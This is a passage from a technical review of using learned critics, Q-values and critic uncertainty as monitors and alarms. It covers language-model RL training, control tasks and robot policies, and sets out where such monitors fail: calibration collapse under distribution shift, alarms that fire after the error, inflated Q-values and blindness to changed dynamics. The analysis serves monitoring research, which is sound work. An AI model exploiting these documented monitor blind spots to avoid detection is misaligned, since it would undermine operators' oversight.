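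Two features of the benchmark make critics look worse than they might in use. First, the reference values are noisy. With 20 continuations, noise alone produces an average error of about 0.09 when the true value is 0.5, and less when it is near 0 or 1. Second, Chen and colleagues kept only problems that the policy solved between 10% and 80% of the time, which removed the easiest and hardest problems, where a score that tracks difficulty would be most informative.

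The result weakens the case for using a critic in training more than in monitoring, because GRPO gets the group average without one. On unseen data, the critic nearly matched that average without needing 40 graded attempts. It could therefore help decide whether to give the policy a question, but it would be much less useful for detecting that an answer has gone wrong halfway through.

### Which way the value moves

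A monitor that watches for sudden drops needs the critic to get at least the direction of change right. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this in *TPPO* in October 2026, using an 8B model learning mathematics. They took 64 training problems with eight answers each, cut every answer at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled up to 128 continuations from each cut. They checked whether the critic's value moved in the same direction between neighbouring cuts as the value estimated from the continuations.

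The standard PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Sampling noise in the reference accounts for some of the disagreement between the two, since many of the measured changes were small. But this noise can only pull the critic's accuracy towards 50%, so it can't explain why accuracy fell below that.

The critic also got large changes wrong. In one answer, the policy correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. Between these two points, the sampled chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

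Wang and colleagues changed the structure of the critic to make it follow such changes. With a final reward of 0 or 1, each new token multiplies the odds of success by a likelihood ratio:

V(sₜ₊₁) / (1 − V(sₜ₊₁)) = V(sₜ) / (1 − V(sₜ)) × P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ, failure)

A token that is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones triples the odds of success, raising a value of 0.5 to 0.75. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the new critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. A standard critic predicts the value separately at each token. Both learn only from the final result.

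To compare the critics fairly, Wang and colleagues trained each on the same frozen policy. The standard critic predicted the direction of a change correctly 50.5% of the time, and the new one 52.7%. When they kept only changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 51.2% and 53.9%. Changing the loss function but not the structure made no real difference.

An alarm that beats a coin toss by only two or three percentage points is nearly useless. Yet policies trained with the new critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on average across seven mathematics benchmarks than policies trained with ordinary PPO. Evidently, a critic can be much better for training and still be poor at predicting whether any single answer is correct.

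The new critic was also more accurate on unseen competition problems, although its error grew towards the end of an answer, as in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues' models had at most 9 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to much larger critics.

### Confidence in a finished answer

Critics predict success much better when they score a complete answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model with PPO on mathematics problems, using a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. They then read the critic's output at the last token as the probability that the answer was right. The team wanted to make models decline questions they would get wrong. The critic was a by-product of training, so the study directly tests whether such a critic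 can be reused to predict success.

Wu and colleagues tested the critic mainly on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems with whole-number answers. They compared its predictions with the confidence that models stated in words. One of these models was a version of the 4B model that they trained to state calibrated confidence. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error, which avoids sorting predictions into arbitrary bins. They also ran the same models, without further training, on SimpleQA, a set of short, obscure factual questions.

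| Test | Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | PPO critic at the last token | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.141 | 38.7% |
| BeyondAIME | 4B model after ordinary PPO, stated | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.518 | 36.1% |
| BeyondAIME | 4B model trained for calibration, stated | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.161 | 39.5% |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5, stated | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.208 | 68.0% |
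| SimpleQA | PPO critic at the last token | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.525 | 3.1% |
| SimpleQA | 4B model trained for calibration, stated | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 | 5.8% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5, stated | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 | 43.8% |

On BeyondAIME, the critic had the lowest calibration error of all 15 scores compared. Its Brier score was 0.141, well below the 0.237 that always predicting 38.7% would give. Its AUROC was 0.02 lower than that of the model trained to state its confidence, but with only 100 problems, this is weak evidence of a real difference. On the easier AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the critic's AUROC was 0.909 and 0.938, and its calibration error was at most 0.07.

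These are good results for a score that required no extra training. The same policy family's stated confidence after ordinary PPO was far too high, with a calibration error of 0.560, so the critic's output contained information missing from the model's stated confidence.

### What survived the change of subject

On SimpleQA, the critic's calibration got much worse, and its ranking got worse but remained useful. The policy answered only 3.1% of the questions correctly, and a calibration error of 0.665 implies that the critic's average score was around 0.7. Wu and colleagues report that a rule of declining whenever the score was below 0.5 made the right choice for 23.6% of questions, so an alarm at 0.5 would have caught less than a quarter of the wrong answers. Declining every question would have been right for 96.9% of them.

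The AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.734. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of wrong answers would also flag about 20% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.881, and about 48% at 0.734.

The results probably differ because calibration depends on the overall success rate and AUROC doesn't. The critic had learned from a policy that solved a fair share of its problems, and its scores stayed high when success became rare. Moving the threshold would correct for the level of the scores but not for the poorer ranking. It would also require many labelled answers, because at a success rate of 3.1%, a sample of 300 would contain only about nine correct ones.

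Wu and colleagues conclude that the critic generalises less well than a model's stated confidence after training. This holds for calibration, but the critic was slightly better at ranking (0.734 against 0.704), so the better choice depends on whether the operator can reset the threshold.

### Drops that come too late

Wu and colleagues also looked at the critic's output token by token. The value fell when the text reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier error that had led to it. It also fell when the policy resorted to guessing or trying every case, and when it had used much of its token budget with little progress. It rose when the policy verified a conclusion or took up a promising approach.

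They explain this by saying that the critic is trained to predict the final result, not to judge the current step. That explanation can be right for slips that the policy usually repairs, because they barely lower its chance of success, and for mistakes that it almost always makes, because the value already reflects them.

But an uncommon error that ruins the answer lowers the true value at once. Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example in which the policy had to find g(4), knowing that f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. It set out to find f(x) when x = 4, instead of the x for which f(x) = 4. The chance of success, estimated by sampling, fell by 0.6 at that step. In the example with sin²x, the true value also fell sharply where the false claim appeared, but the critic's prediction didn't. So the late drops are probably due at least partly to inaccurate critics, and not only to what a value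 function measures. Wu and colleagues' evidence on this point is only a set of examples without sampled continuations, so they don't show how much each cause contributes.

Even an exact value would detect errors imperfectly. In another example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the chance of success, estimated by sampling, fell by 0.3 at one step of a simple fraction problem and rose by 0.4 at the next, although neither step was meaningfully wrong or insightful.

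An alarm that depends on a visible contradiction therefore comes long after the mistake. The delay does little harm when the task is a mathematics problem, since nobody has used the answer yet. A coding agent, however, may have acted on its mistaken assumption many steps before a contradiction appears, and in some runs none ever appears.

### Predicting the size of an error

Many tasks need a finer measure of success than right or wrong. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to estimate numbers from text. One task was to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal from a description. People with diabetes need this number to work out an insulin dose. The other task was to estimate the price of a household appliance from its product listing.

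Their method, CARE-PPO, makes the reward a function of the error ξ, the absolute difference between the estimate and the true number. They tried two forms:

- linear: reward = −ξ
- Gaussian: reward = α exp(−ξ² / 2σ²), with σ = 10 and α = 8

For the linear form, an ideal critic predicts the negative of the expected error, in grams or dollars. The Gaussian form, divided by α, gives a score between 0 and 1. An error of 7.5 grams scores about 0.75, and an error of 30 grams scores about 0.01.

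The Gaussian score can be mistaken for a probability. A value of 0.5 could mean that the estimate is sure to be about 12 grams off, or that it is equally likely to be perfect or wildly wrong. Someone choosing an insulin dose would want to know which. For comparison, Dhaliwal and colleagues trained a critic on a binary reward of 1 if the estimate is within 7.5 grams or 5 dollars and 0 otherwise. Ideally, that critic outputs the probability that the estimate is within those limits.

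The scores were judged by the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), which compares two curves. The first tracks the average error of the remaining predictions as the least confident are removed step by step. The second tracks the same average when the predictions with the largest true errors are removed first, which is the best possible order. AUSE is the area between the curves, so 0 is a perfect score.

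The tests under distribution shift used 500 descriptions in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic for the meal models, which had trained on English descriptions, and 4,000 electronics products for the price models. The table shows AUSE for the 8B models. The alternative scores came from token probabilities, entropy and two kinds of stated confidence. The last column takes the best alternative for each of the three policies and gives the range of their results.

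| Test | Critic, binary reward | Critic, linear reward | Critic, Gaussian reward | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals in English | 2.93 | 2.59 | 2.58 | 4.00–5.26 |
| Meals in five other languages | 5.96 | 4.92 | 5.76 | 8.71–10.66 |
| Appliances | 2.94 | 2.86 | 2.52 | 7.55–9.45 |
| Electronics | 4.86 | 3.49 | 3.66 | 10.25–14.37 |

The critics beat the alternatives in every test, including under both shifts. Their AUSE rose under shift, about doubling on meals, but the policies' errors rose too. The Gaussian model's average error on meals, for example, went from 10.4 to 24.6 grams. AUSE divided by average error was between 0.18 and 0.30 for every critic, model size and test. Under shift, this ratio rose in half the cases and fell in the other half, so relative to the size of the errors, the critics ranked unfamiliar cases about as well as familiar ones.

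Dhaliwal and colleagues found that, for the 8B models trained with the linear and Gaussian rewards, average error differed by only about 2 grams between English and non-English descriptions of the same meals. Most of the increase of 10 grams or more under the language shift must therefore have come from other differences, such as the kinds of meals.

AUSE measures only ranking, so adding 50 to every score, or squaring a set of positive scores, would leave it unchanged. On SimpleQA, the critic's ranking remained partly accurate while its calibration failed, so a good AUSE under distribution shift doesn't mean that a monitor's old threshold still works.

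Dhaliwal and colleagues also designed the linear and Gaussian rewards to make the critic informative, which most training runs don't do. This objection is weaker for the binary critic, which beat every alternative even though its reward depends only on whether the error is within the tolerance. The critic had another advantage that is harder to discount, because they chose the policy checkpoint with the lowest validation error but the critic checkpoint with the best AUSE. A critic from an ordinary run would not have been selected this way, and the benefit of this selection could be anything from trivial to large.

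The critic took 74 milliseconds on average to score a finished answer, which added 2.4% to the 3,108 milliseconds the policy took to write it. Scoring was fast because the critic processes the whole text in one pass. Scoring every token as the policy writes it would add much more overhead than a single pass at the end.

Dhaliwal and colleagues gave the meal models 500 requests that had nothing to do with food. The 4B model trained with the linear reward treated 29% of them as meals and estimated their carbohydrates. The experiment measured only the policy's behaviour, not whether the critic would have given those answers low scores. Low scores would have been a valuable warning that the task was outside the model's competence.

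### Why both sets of results can be true

A critic can have an AUROC near 0.9 for finished answers and still do no better than chance on changes within an answer, because the two tests measure different abilities. Suppose a critic responds only to the difficulty of the question. Half of the questions are easy, and the policy answers 90% of them correctly. The other half are hard, and the policy answers 10% of them correctly. The critic gives every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1.

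This imaginary critic is perfectly calibrated. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, 81% of the time the right answer comes from an easy question and the wrong one from a hard question, so the right answer scores higher. In another 18% of draws, both questions are equally hard and the scores tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. That is higher than the real critic's result on BeyondAIME, even though the imaginary critic can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question or find the faulty step.

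Wu and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss choosing the best of several answers. Deciding which questions to decline requires a score that distinguishes between prompts, while choosing among answers requires one that distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. A perfectly calibrated score may not distinguish between those answers at all.

Scores for finished answers probably contain some information about the answers themselves, not just the questions. A complete answer shows whether the policy verified its result or ended with a guess, and the critic's value responds to such signs. Wu and colleagues also found that weighting votes by their trained confidence scores picked answers better than majority voting did, which could not have happened if all answers to a question had the same score. It is still unknown how much of the critic's AUROC on BeyondAIME comes from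 the answers and how much from the questions, but measuring AUROC separately for each question, over repeated attempts, would show this.

An operator deciding whether to deliver an answer, decline or pass the question to a stronger system can use information about either the question or the particular run. A critic's score at the last token is a reasonable candidate here if the questions resemble the training data or the operator has labelled examples for resetting the threshold. Deciding whether to interrupt a run halfway through requires information about that run, and standard critics have had discouraging test results on this.

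To get confidence scores for individual steps, Wu and colleagues dropped the critic and trained the policy to state a number beside each step of its written solution. They had no labels for the steps, so they combined the numbers into one score and trained that score on the final result. Taking the lowest number worked better at the step level than multiplying them all. Ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.11, which is a sensible score for a failed solution, so training does little to lower the number for any single step. If the score is the minimum, at least one step must be rated 0.11 to produce the same score.

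With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, the AUROC for steps on BeyondAIME was 0.788 with the minimum and 0.741 with the product, compared with 0.617 for the untrained model. Both results are well below the 0.863 that the minimum version reached for whole answers. The step scores also cover only the tidy solution that the policy writes after its private reasoning, so they are available only after most of the work is done.

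## Q-values and critic uncertainty as alarms in control tasks

Researchers have tested two kinds of alarm based on Q-values in simulated control tasks, where they can let an agent fail hundreds of times and record the exact step of each failure. One uses a classifier, trained on labelled runs, to recognise the Q-values that tend to come before a failure. The other uses disagreement among several critics as a sign that the agent is in an unfamiliar state.

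### Learning which Q-values come before a failure

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, monitored agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates a Q-value for every available action and takes the action with the highest one. Their monitor reads the Q-values but needs no access to the agent's weights or training data. It works like this:

1. Run the trained agent from many random starting states and record the Q-values of all actions at every step.
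2. Label each episode unsafe if it contains a safety violation, such as a collision, and safe otherwise.
3. Divide each Q-value by a fixed width d and round up. States in which every action gets the same whole number form one group.
4. Describe each episode by a list of ones and zeros that records which groups the agent visited.
5. Train a random forest to predict the label from the list. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the episodes.
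6. During a new episode, update the list after every step and average the trees' predictions to get a probability of a violation. Compute a 95% confidence interval around that average, and raise an alarm when its upper end reaches 50%.

For example, with d = 0.2 and two actions, a state with Q-values of 1.31 and 1.58 and a state with Q-values of 1.38 and 1.45 both map to 7 and 8, so they belong to the same group. In a driving task with five actions, this grouping reduced 115,730 distinct states to 136 groups.

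The alarm uses the forest's estimate of risk rather than the raw Q-value. In the Cart-Pole task, the agent earns 1 point for every step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, so its Q-values estimate how long the pole will stay up. The safety violation, however, is the cart rolling more than 2.4 units from the centre. The forest learns from labelled episodes which Q-values tend to occur in runs that end this way, whether those values are high, low or merely unusual. It can therefore estimate risk from ordinary Q-values, without the separate training that a safety critic needs.

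Zolfagharian and colleagues also tested the monitor on two other tasks. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb the right-hand hill without crossing the left border. In Highway Driving, a car has to keep up its speed without hitting other vehicles. The forests were trained on 2,200 to 4,000 episodes per task, including 215 to 279 violations. The table shows results on 1,000 further episodes of each task.

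| Task | Violations detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that were wrong | Average warning | Shortest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 10% | 104.5 steps | 67 steps |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 1% | 74 steps | 57 steps |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 53% | 3 steps | 1 step |

The first two results are excellent, but the driving result is much weaker. The monitor missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Driving is the only one of the three tasks with other moving vehicles, some of them out of the agent's view. Recording how often the agent visited each group, rather than just whether it did, improved overall accuracy later in the episode but raised false alarms to 67.

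The 95% interval is the average prediction plus or minus 1.96σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions and m is the number of trees. Adding trees narrows the interval without providing new evidence about the agent. Raising the alarm when the upper end passes 50% in effect lowers the threshold for the average prediction. If each of 100 trees predicts either safe or unsafe, the alarm goes off once 41 predict unsafe. Waiting for the lower end to pass 50% raises the threshold instead. In Cart-Pole, this removed all 11 false alarms but shortened the average warning to 83 steps.

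It is also unclear how much the Q-values contribute. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose them partly because they are more compact than the full state. This is true in the driving task, which has 15 state variables and five actions, but not in Mountain-Car, which has two state variables and three actions. A forest trained on the car's position and speed with the same labels might do just as well, but they don't report that comparison. They also chose d by checking how early and how accurately the monitor worked in running episodes, which would inflate the results if those were the test episodes.

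The method works only on agents that were trained with Q-learning, choose from discrete actions and follow a deterministic policy. This rules out most robot arms, whose motor commands are continuous, and language models that sample their tokens. An operator also needs a few hundred labelled failures from the same agent, and has to rebuild the monitor if the agent's Q-values change.

### Why Q-values tend to be too high

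An operator without labelled failures might set an alarm directly on the agent's highest Q-value. Unfortunately, Q-learning tends to make that number too high. After each step, it updates the Q-value of the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is the highest Q-value of any action in the next state. When the estimates contain random errors, the maximum is more likely to come from an action whose error is positive.

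Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 12 or 8. The higher estimate is 12 unless both errors are negative, so it is 12 three times out of four and averages 11. With four such actions, the average is 11.75. The update passes this excess back to the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. If every state had two equally good actions with errors of this size, and γ were 0.99, the value ten steps back would be about 9.5 too high. (The bias is smaller when one action is clearly the best.)

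Now suppose the alarm goes off when the highest Q-value is below 9, and the agent reaches a state where both actions are worth 8. Each estimate is 10 or 6, and the higher one is 10 three times out of four. The alarm therefore misses this state 75% of the time, before counting any overestimation passed back from later states.

Raising the alarm threshold would correct for overestimated Q-values only if the overestimation were uniform. It is larger where the estimates are noisier, which is often where the critic had the least data, so values can be most inflated in the states where an alarm is most needed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot system in which a language model sometimes proposed invalid skills, such as picking up a table. The Q-functions had never been trained on such requests and gave some of them erroneously high values, so the system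 selected them and an alarm for low values would not have gone off.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing the next action with one set of estimates and estimating its value with another. In the example above, the second estimate of the chosen action would average 10. Zolfagharian and colleagues used this method for their agents, although their monitor could tolerate some bias because the forest is trained on the Q-values as they are. PPO's critics estimate the current policy's value without taking a maximum, so they avoid this source of bias.

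### Disagreement among critics

The robot system detected the invalid requests by measuring the variance among the outputs of several trained Q-functions. The variance was about ten times as large for invalid requests as for familiar ones, so a threshold could separate the two.

Critics trained from different random starting weights end up with similar estimates where the data determine the answer, but their estimates can differ elsewhere. Their disagreement therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The spread that a distributional critic predicts is different, because it comes from randomness in the outcomes and remains however much data there is. Dropout takes less compute because it gets several estimates from a single network. It switches off a random selection of units on each pass, and the variation between passes is used as the uncertainty estimate.

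Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a detector called UBOOD. In its ensemble version, ten output heads on a shared network each estimate the Q-values, and the variance between heads is the uncertainty. UBOOD flags a state and action as unfamiliar if their uncertainty exceeds a threshold c:

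c = mean uncertainty on the training data + one standard deviation

The threshold is dynamic because it moves as training adds data and changes the uncertainties. The operator can set it without examples of unfamiliar states but can't choose the false alarm rate. If the uncertainties followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar steps would exceed the threshold, and a monitor that stopped the agent at the first such step would interrupt nearly every long run.

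The tests used a small grid world with two rooms and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket on a pad. After training, the researchers moved the start and goal in the grid world, and the landing pad in Lunar Lander, increasingly far from their usual positions. They scored detection by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. The ensembles' F1 score in the grid world ranged from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a much larger one, and their best score on Lunar Lander was 0.903. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the grid world and between 0.280 and 0.484 on Lunar Lander, with no clear relation to the size of the change.

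The score of 0.674 is barely above the 0.667 that flagging every step would earn if the familiar and altered sets were the same size. The labels probably account for much of this. In training, the agent started in one of columns 0–4 and the goal was in one of columns 7–11. The smallest change shifted these ranges to 1–5 and 6–10, and the test counted every resulting step as unfamiliar. Yet 64% of the altered episodes would combine a start column and a goal column that training had already covered. A detector that correctly recognised these episodes as familiar would lose points.

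### Policy entropy and the 2021 benchmark

UBOOD requires an agent that learns Q-values. For agents trained with PPO, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, tried the randomness of the policy itself:

H(π(s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Policy entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when it picks every action equally often. Training was expected to lower it in familiar states and leave it higher elsewhere.

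Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues trained agents on four levels of CoinRun, a platform game that can generate new levels, and kept the 8 policies out of 40 that reached the maximum return. The entropy of the finished policies separated training levels from new ones with a median AUROC of only 0.63. Three detectors that used the images alone had medians of 0.65 to 0.69. Policies saved after the first training update did best, at 0.74, although training had barely begun to lower their entropy. The researchers suspect that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that matter for the task. An operator could keep an early copy of the policy to detect unfamiliar images, but its entropy wouldn't measure the deployed policy's confidence.

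*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compares ensembles, dropout and DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units. The benchmark changes physical quantities such as gravity in Cart-Pole and Pendulum, and corrupts the images in Pong.

The headline figures come from the best of several trials and are higher than the averages. When the pole in Cart-Pole was four times its usual length, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.993 in its best trial and 0.883 on average over five. DropConnect averaged 0.880, but its results varied more. In Pong, the ensemble was far better at detecting motion blur, with a best score of 0.910 against 0.707 for DropConnect. All three methods were weak on Pendulum, where dropout had the highest average, 0.684, and the ensemble reached only about 0.60. Pendulum has continuous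 actions and needed a different training algorithm, which Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro think may have affected the results.

Ensembles were the most dependable of these early methods, but training and running many critics takes a lot of compute. Some actor-critic algorithms, including SAC, normally train two critics anyway. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses the difference between critics' value estimates to detect unfamiliar conditions.

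### Familiar states with unfamiliar futures

A robot at the entrance to a building may be in a familiar place but about to enter a room it has never seen. A detector that checks only the current state would miss this, but uncertainty about that state's value should already be high, because the value depends on what happens in the room.

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, estimate this uncertainty without an ensemble. They start with a network g that has random weights and never trains, and use it to define an artificial reward:

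r = g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′)

In the discounted sum of these rewards along a run, each −γg term cancels the g term at the start of the next reward, so only g(s, a) for the first state and action remains. This makes g exactly the Q-function for this reward, so the correct Q-values are known in advance.

A second network, u, then learns the Q-function for the artificial reward from recorded data, as an ordinary critic would. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u can recover g. If the policy will leave the data three steps from now, u can already differ from g in the current state, because each update relies on the estimate for the next step. The uncertainty score is the squared difference between u and g. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the score's expected value equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained Q-functions. The method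 is called universal because both networks also take a description of the task or policy as input.

The experiment tests whether an agent can recognise tasks beyond its competence. The agent must open a door of a given colour in a grid world. It learns from recordings of an expert that always fails at certain tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before each attempt, the agent may reject some of the colours, and it is then given one of the others. In the largest grids, rejecting colours at random gave an average return of 3.39. Rejecting the most uncertain colours raised this to 4.64 with an ensemble of 3 critics, 6.53 with an ensemble of 35, and 6.72 with the new method.

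### Familiar states with changed physics

Critic uncertainty can't detect a change in how the environment responds to actions until the change affects the states the system reaches. If a robot's motors weaken while it stands in a familiar position, the critics receive the same input and agree as much as before. The change becomes visible only when the robot moves and ends up somewhere unexpected.

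*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) therefore monitors transitions from one state to the next. Five networks learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one. An alarm goes off if all five networks' reconstruction errors exceed a threshold set from normal runs. The table compares this detector's AUROC with UBOOD's, including on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

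| Task | UBOOD, unfamiliar states | Transition detector, unfamiliar states | UBOOD, changed physics | Transition detector, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.583 | 0.714 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.376 | 0.860 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.737 |

UBOOD and the transition detector perform similarly on unfamiliar states, except on Ant. The transition detector is better on every task when the physics changes, and UBOOD's score of 0.376 on Ant means it tended to rate the altered robot as more familiar than the normal one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UBOOD, because Prashant and colleagues used its dropout version, which had done badly in the original tests. An ensemble might do better on unfamiliar states, but its critics would still receive the same inputs when only the physics changed.

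The guarantee in the paper's title also needs qualifying. Prashant and colleagues say their threshold guarantees a chosen detection rate, but they set it using only data from the training environment. With that data, they can control how often normal transitions trigger the alarm, but not how many abnormal transitions it will catch, since that depends on what goes wrong.

Changes in an environment's dynamics remain hard to detect, even with methods built for the purpose. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in Lunar Lander. Several detectors easily identified corrupted observations and sudden switches between operating conditions, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were hard to detect. The agent was a Deep Q-Network, but the detectors scored its states and transitions, not its Q-values. The benchmark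 compared scores recorded after an anomaly began to scores from normal runs at the same time step, because a score that rises during every landing would otherwise appear to detect the anomaly.

More elaborate transition scores don't necessarily improve detection. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing the likelihood of a transition with that of its reverse works better than using the forward score alone. It found no advantage, and the forward score gave earlier alarms.

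### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

All of these detectors detect unfamiliar conditions, while an operator usually wants to know about danger. Either can occur without the other, but they often occur together. In Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues' tests, for instance, the ensembles' uncertainty rose as the agent's return fell.

The door experiment also shows that novelty can be harmless. Zanger and colleagues tried rejecting the colours with the highest scores from random network distillation, a standard measure of an input's unfamiliarity that ignores what will happen later. In the largest grids, this gave an average return of 2.25, compared with 3.39 from rejecting colours at random, and it did worse than random at every other grid size too. So the colours that looked most novel must have been, on average, ones the agent could handle relatively well.

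Many tests can't reveal false alarms in unfamiliar situations that the agent handles well. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only the altered environments in which the trained agent failed, so their benchmark had no unfamiliar environments where it succeeded. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues leave open how policy entropy behaves when a policy copes well with new levels. This matters because developers often train agents to handle new situations.

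The highway agent met danger in familiar conditions, crashing in 59 of 1,000 episodes on the same simulated road where it had trained. More training data would not make disagreement between critics a better warning of such crashes. With enough data, every critic would give state B from the earlier example its true value of 8, and their disagreement would be close to zero despite the 10% chance of a crash.

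In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) train five critics to predict future safety costs and discourage the policy from taking actions on which the critics disagree. They caution that disagreement doesn't prove an action unsafe and that agreement doesn't prove it safe, and they discard the critics after training. The critics also learn from the same target values, so if those targets are wrong, all five can make the same mistake without disagreeing.

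Disagreement between critics is more useful for deciding whether to trust a value than for measuring danger. When critics agree on a low value, the agent will probably do badly by the standards of its reward. When they disagree, the operator has little reason to trust the value, even if it is high. The robot system rejected invalid skills on this basis. Agreement on a high value is reassuring only if the physics hasn't changed, the critics don't share an error, and there is no rare disaster that barely lowers the average.

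## Value estimates as failure detectors for robots

The agents in those control tasks had Q-values because Q-learning uses them to choose actions. Many newer robot policies have nothing equivalent. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "make a sandwich", and outputs a short sequence of motor commands called an action chunk. Liufu, Guo and colleagues note in *RePO-VLA* (2026) that most VLA training still consists of imitating successful demonstrations. People record these demonstrations by operating the robot by remote control. The recordings contain no reward, so training produces no critic.

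A policy's output doesn't show how a task is going. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) gives the example of a two-armed robot at a sandwich station, which produces the same kind of motor commands whether it is working correctly, stuck on the lettuce or about to add a second patty. Sa and colleagues, of Chef Robotics, considered reinforcement learning impractical there because trial and error on a live station would be slow, wasteful of food and unsafe without supervision, and because soft food is hard to simulate.

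The alternative is to train a separate value model on recorded runs, as TAIL-Safe did for grasping. Most such models estimate progress, such as the fraction of the run that has elapsed. If every recorded run succeeded, the ideal output is the progress expected of a run that will succeed. That output contains no information about the chance of failure, and the training data doesn't determine what it should be after the robot drops something.

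### Values that only training uses

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a separate value model in RECAP, the training method for its 2025 policy π*0.6. Sa and colleagues describe a value model that learns from the robot's own attempts and from operators' corrections, and predicts the number of steps left until the task is complete. RECAP uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would be expected to do. It then converts the advantage into a yes-or-no label and trains the policy with that label as an extra input, but no operator reads the label while the robot works.

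RePO-VLA also uses values as an input to the policy. Liufu and colleagues give every frame of their training recordings a value between 0 and 1. Successful runs and successful corrections get 1, and the mistakes that made a correction necessary get 0. Runs that failed outright often begin well, so their frames get a value that shrinks with time:

vₜ = V × (1 − t/T)³

T is the length of the run, and V is a learned score for the whole run, based on how closely its video features resemble those of successful runs. A frame halfway through the run gets one eighth of V.

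When the robot is deployed, the policy receives a constant value of 1, which conditions it to act as it would in a successful run. The value stays at 1 even if the robot has just dropped everything. The method raised average success under deliberate disturbances from 20% to 75%, which is a good result for training but almost no evidence that the learned score would work as an alarm. The score affects only the labels of failed runs, and those labels can be useful on average even if many individual ones are wrong.

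### One value for training and another for alarms

Sa and colleagues designed ValueFormer to estimate a value that an operator could also use live. It is a small network with 3.5 million trainable parameters on top of a frozen image encoder. Twice a second, it processes the last eight seconds of images and joint positions. The robot makes a burger by adding six ingredients in order: bottom bun, patty, cheese, tomato, lettuce and top bun.

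For a successful run with N frames, the target at frame k is the discounted return from a single reward of 1 at the end, γ^(N−1−k), with γ = 0.99. It rises from about 0.23 to 1 over a typical 73-second run. The same rule would give zero at every frame of a failed run, including the frames before anything went wrong. For an ordinary critic, this is correct, because it averages over good and failed runs that look alike at first. Sa and colleagues did not want healthy-looking frames to receive low scores, so they chose a different target for failed runs:

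- up to the failure at frame f: vₖ = γ^(N−1−k)
- after the failure: vₖ = v_f × γ^(k−f)

The target value follows the success curve until the failure and then decays. An annotator marks only the stage at which the run failed, and the formula places the failure point f at the start of that stage, assuming all six stages take equally long. The target value peaks at 0.33 if the run fails at the patty stage, 0.41 at the cheese stage and 0.64 at the lettuce stage.

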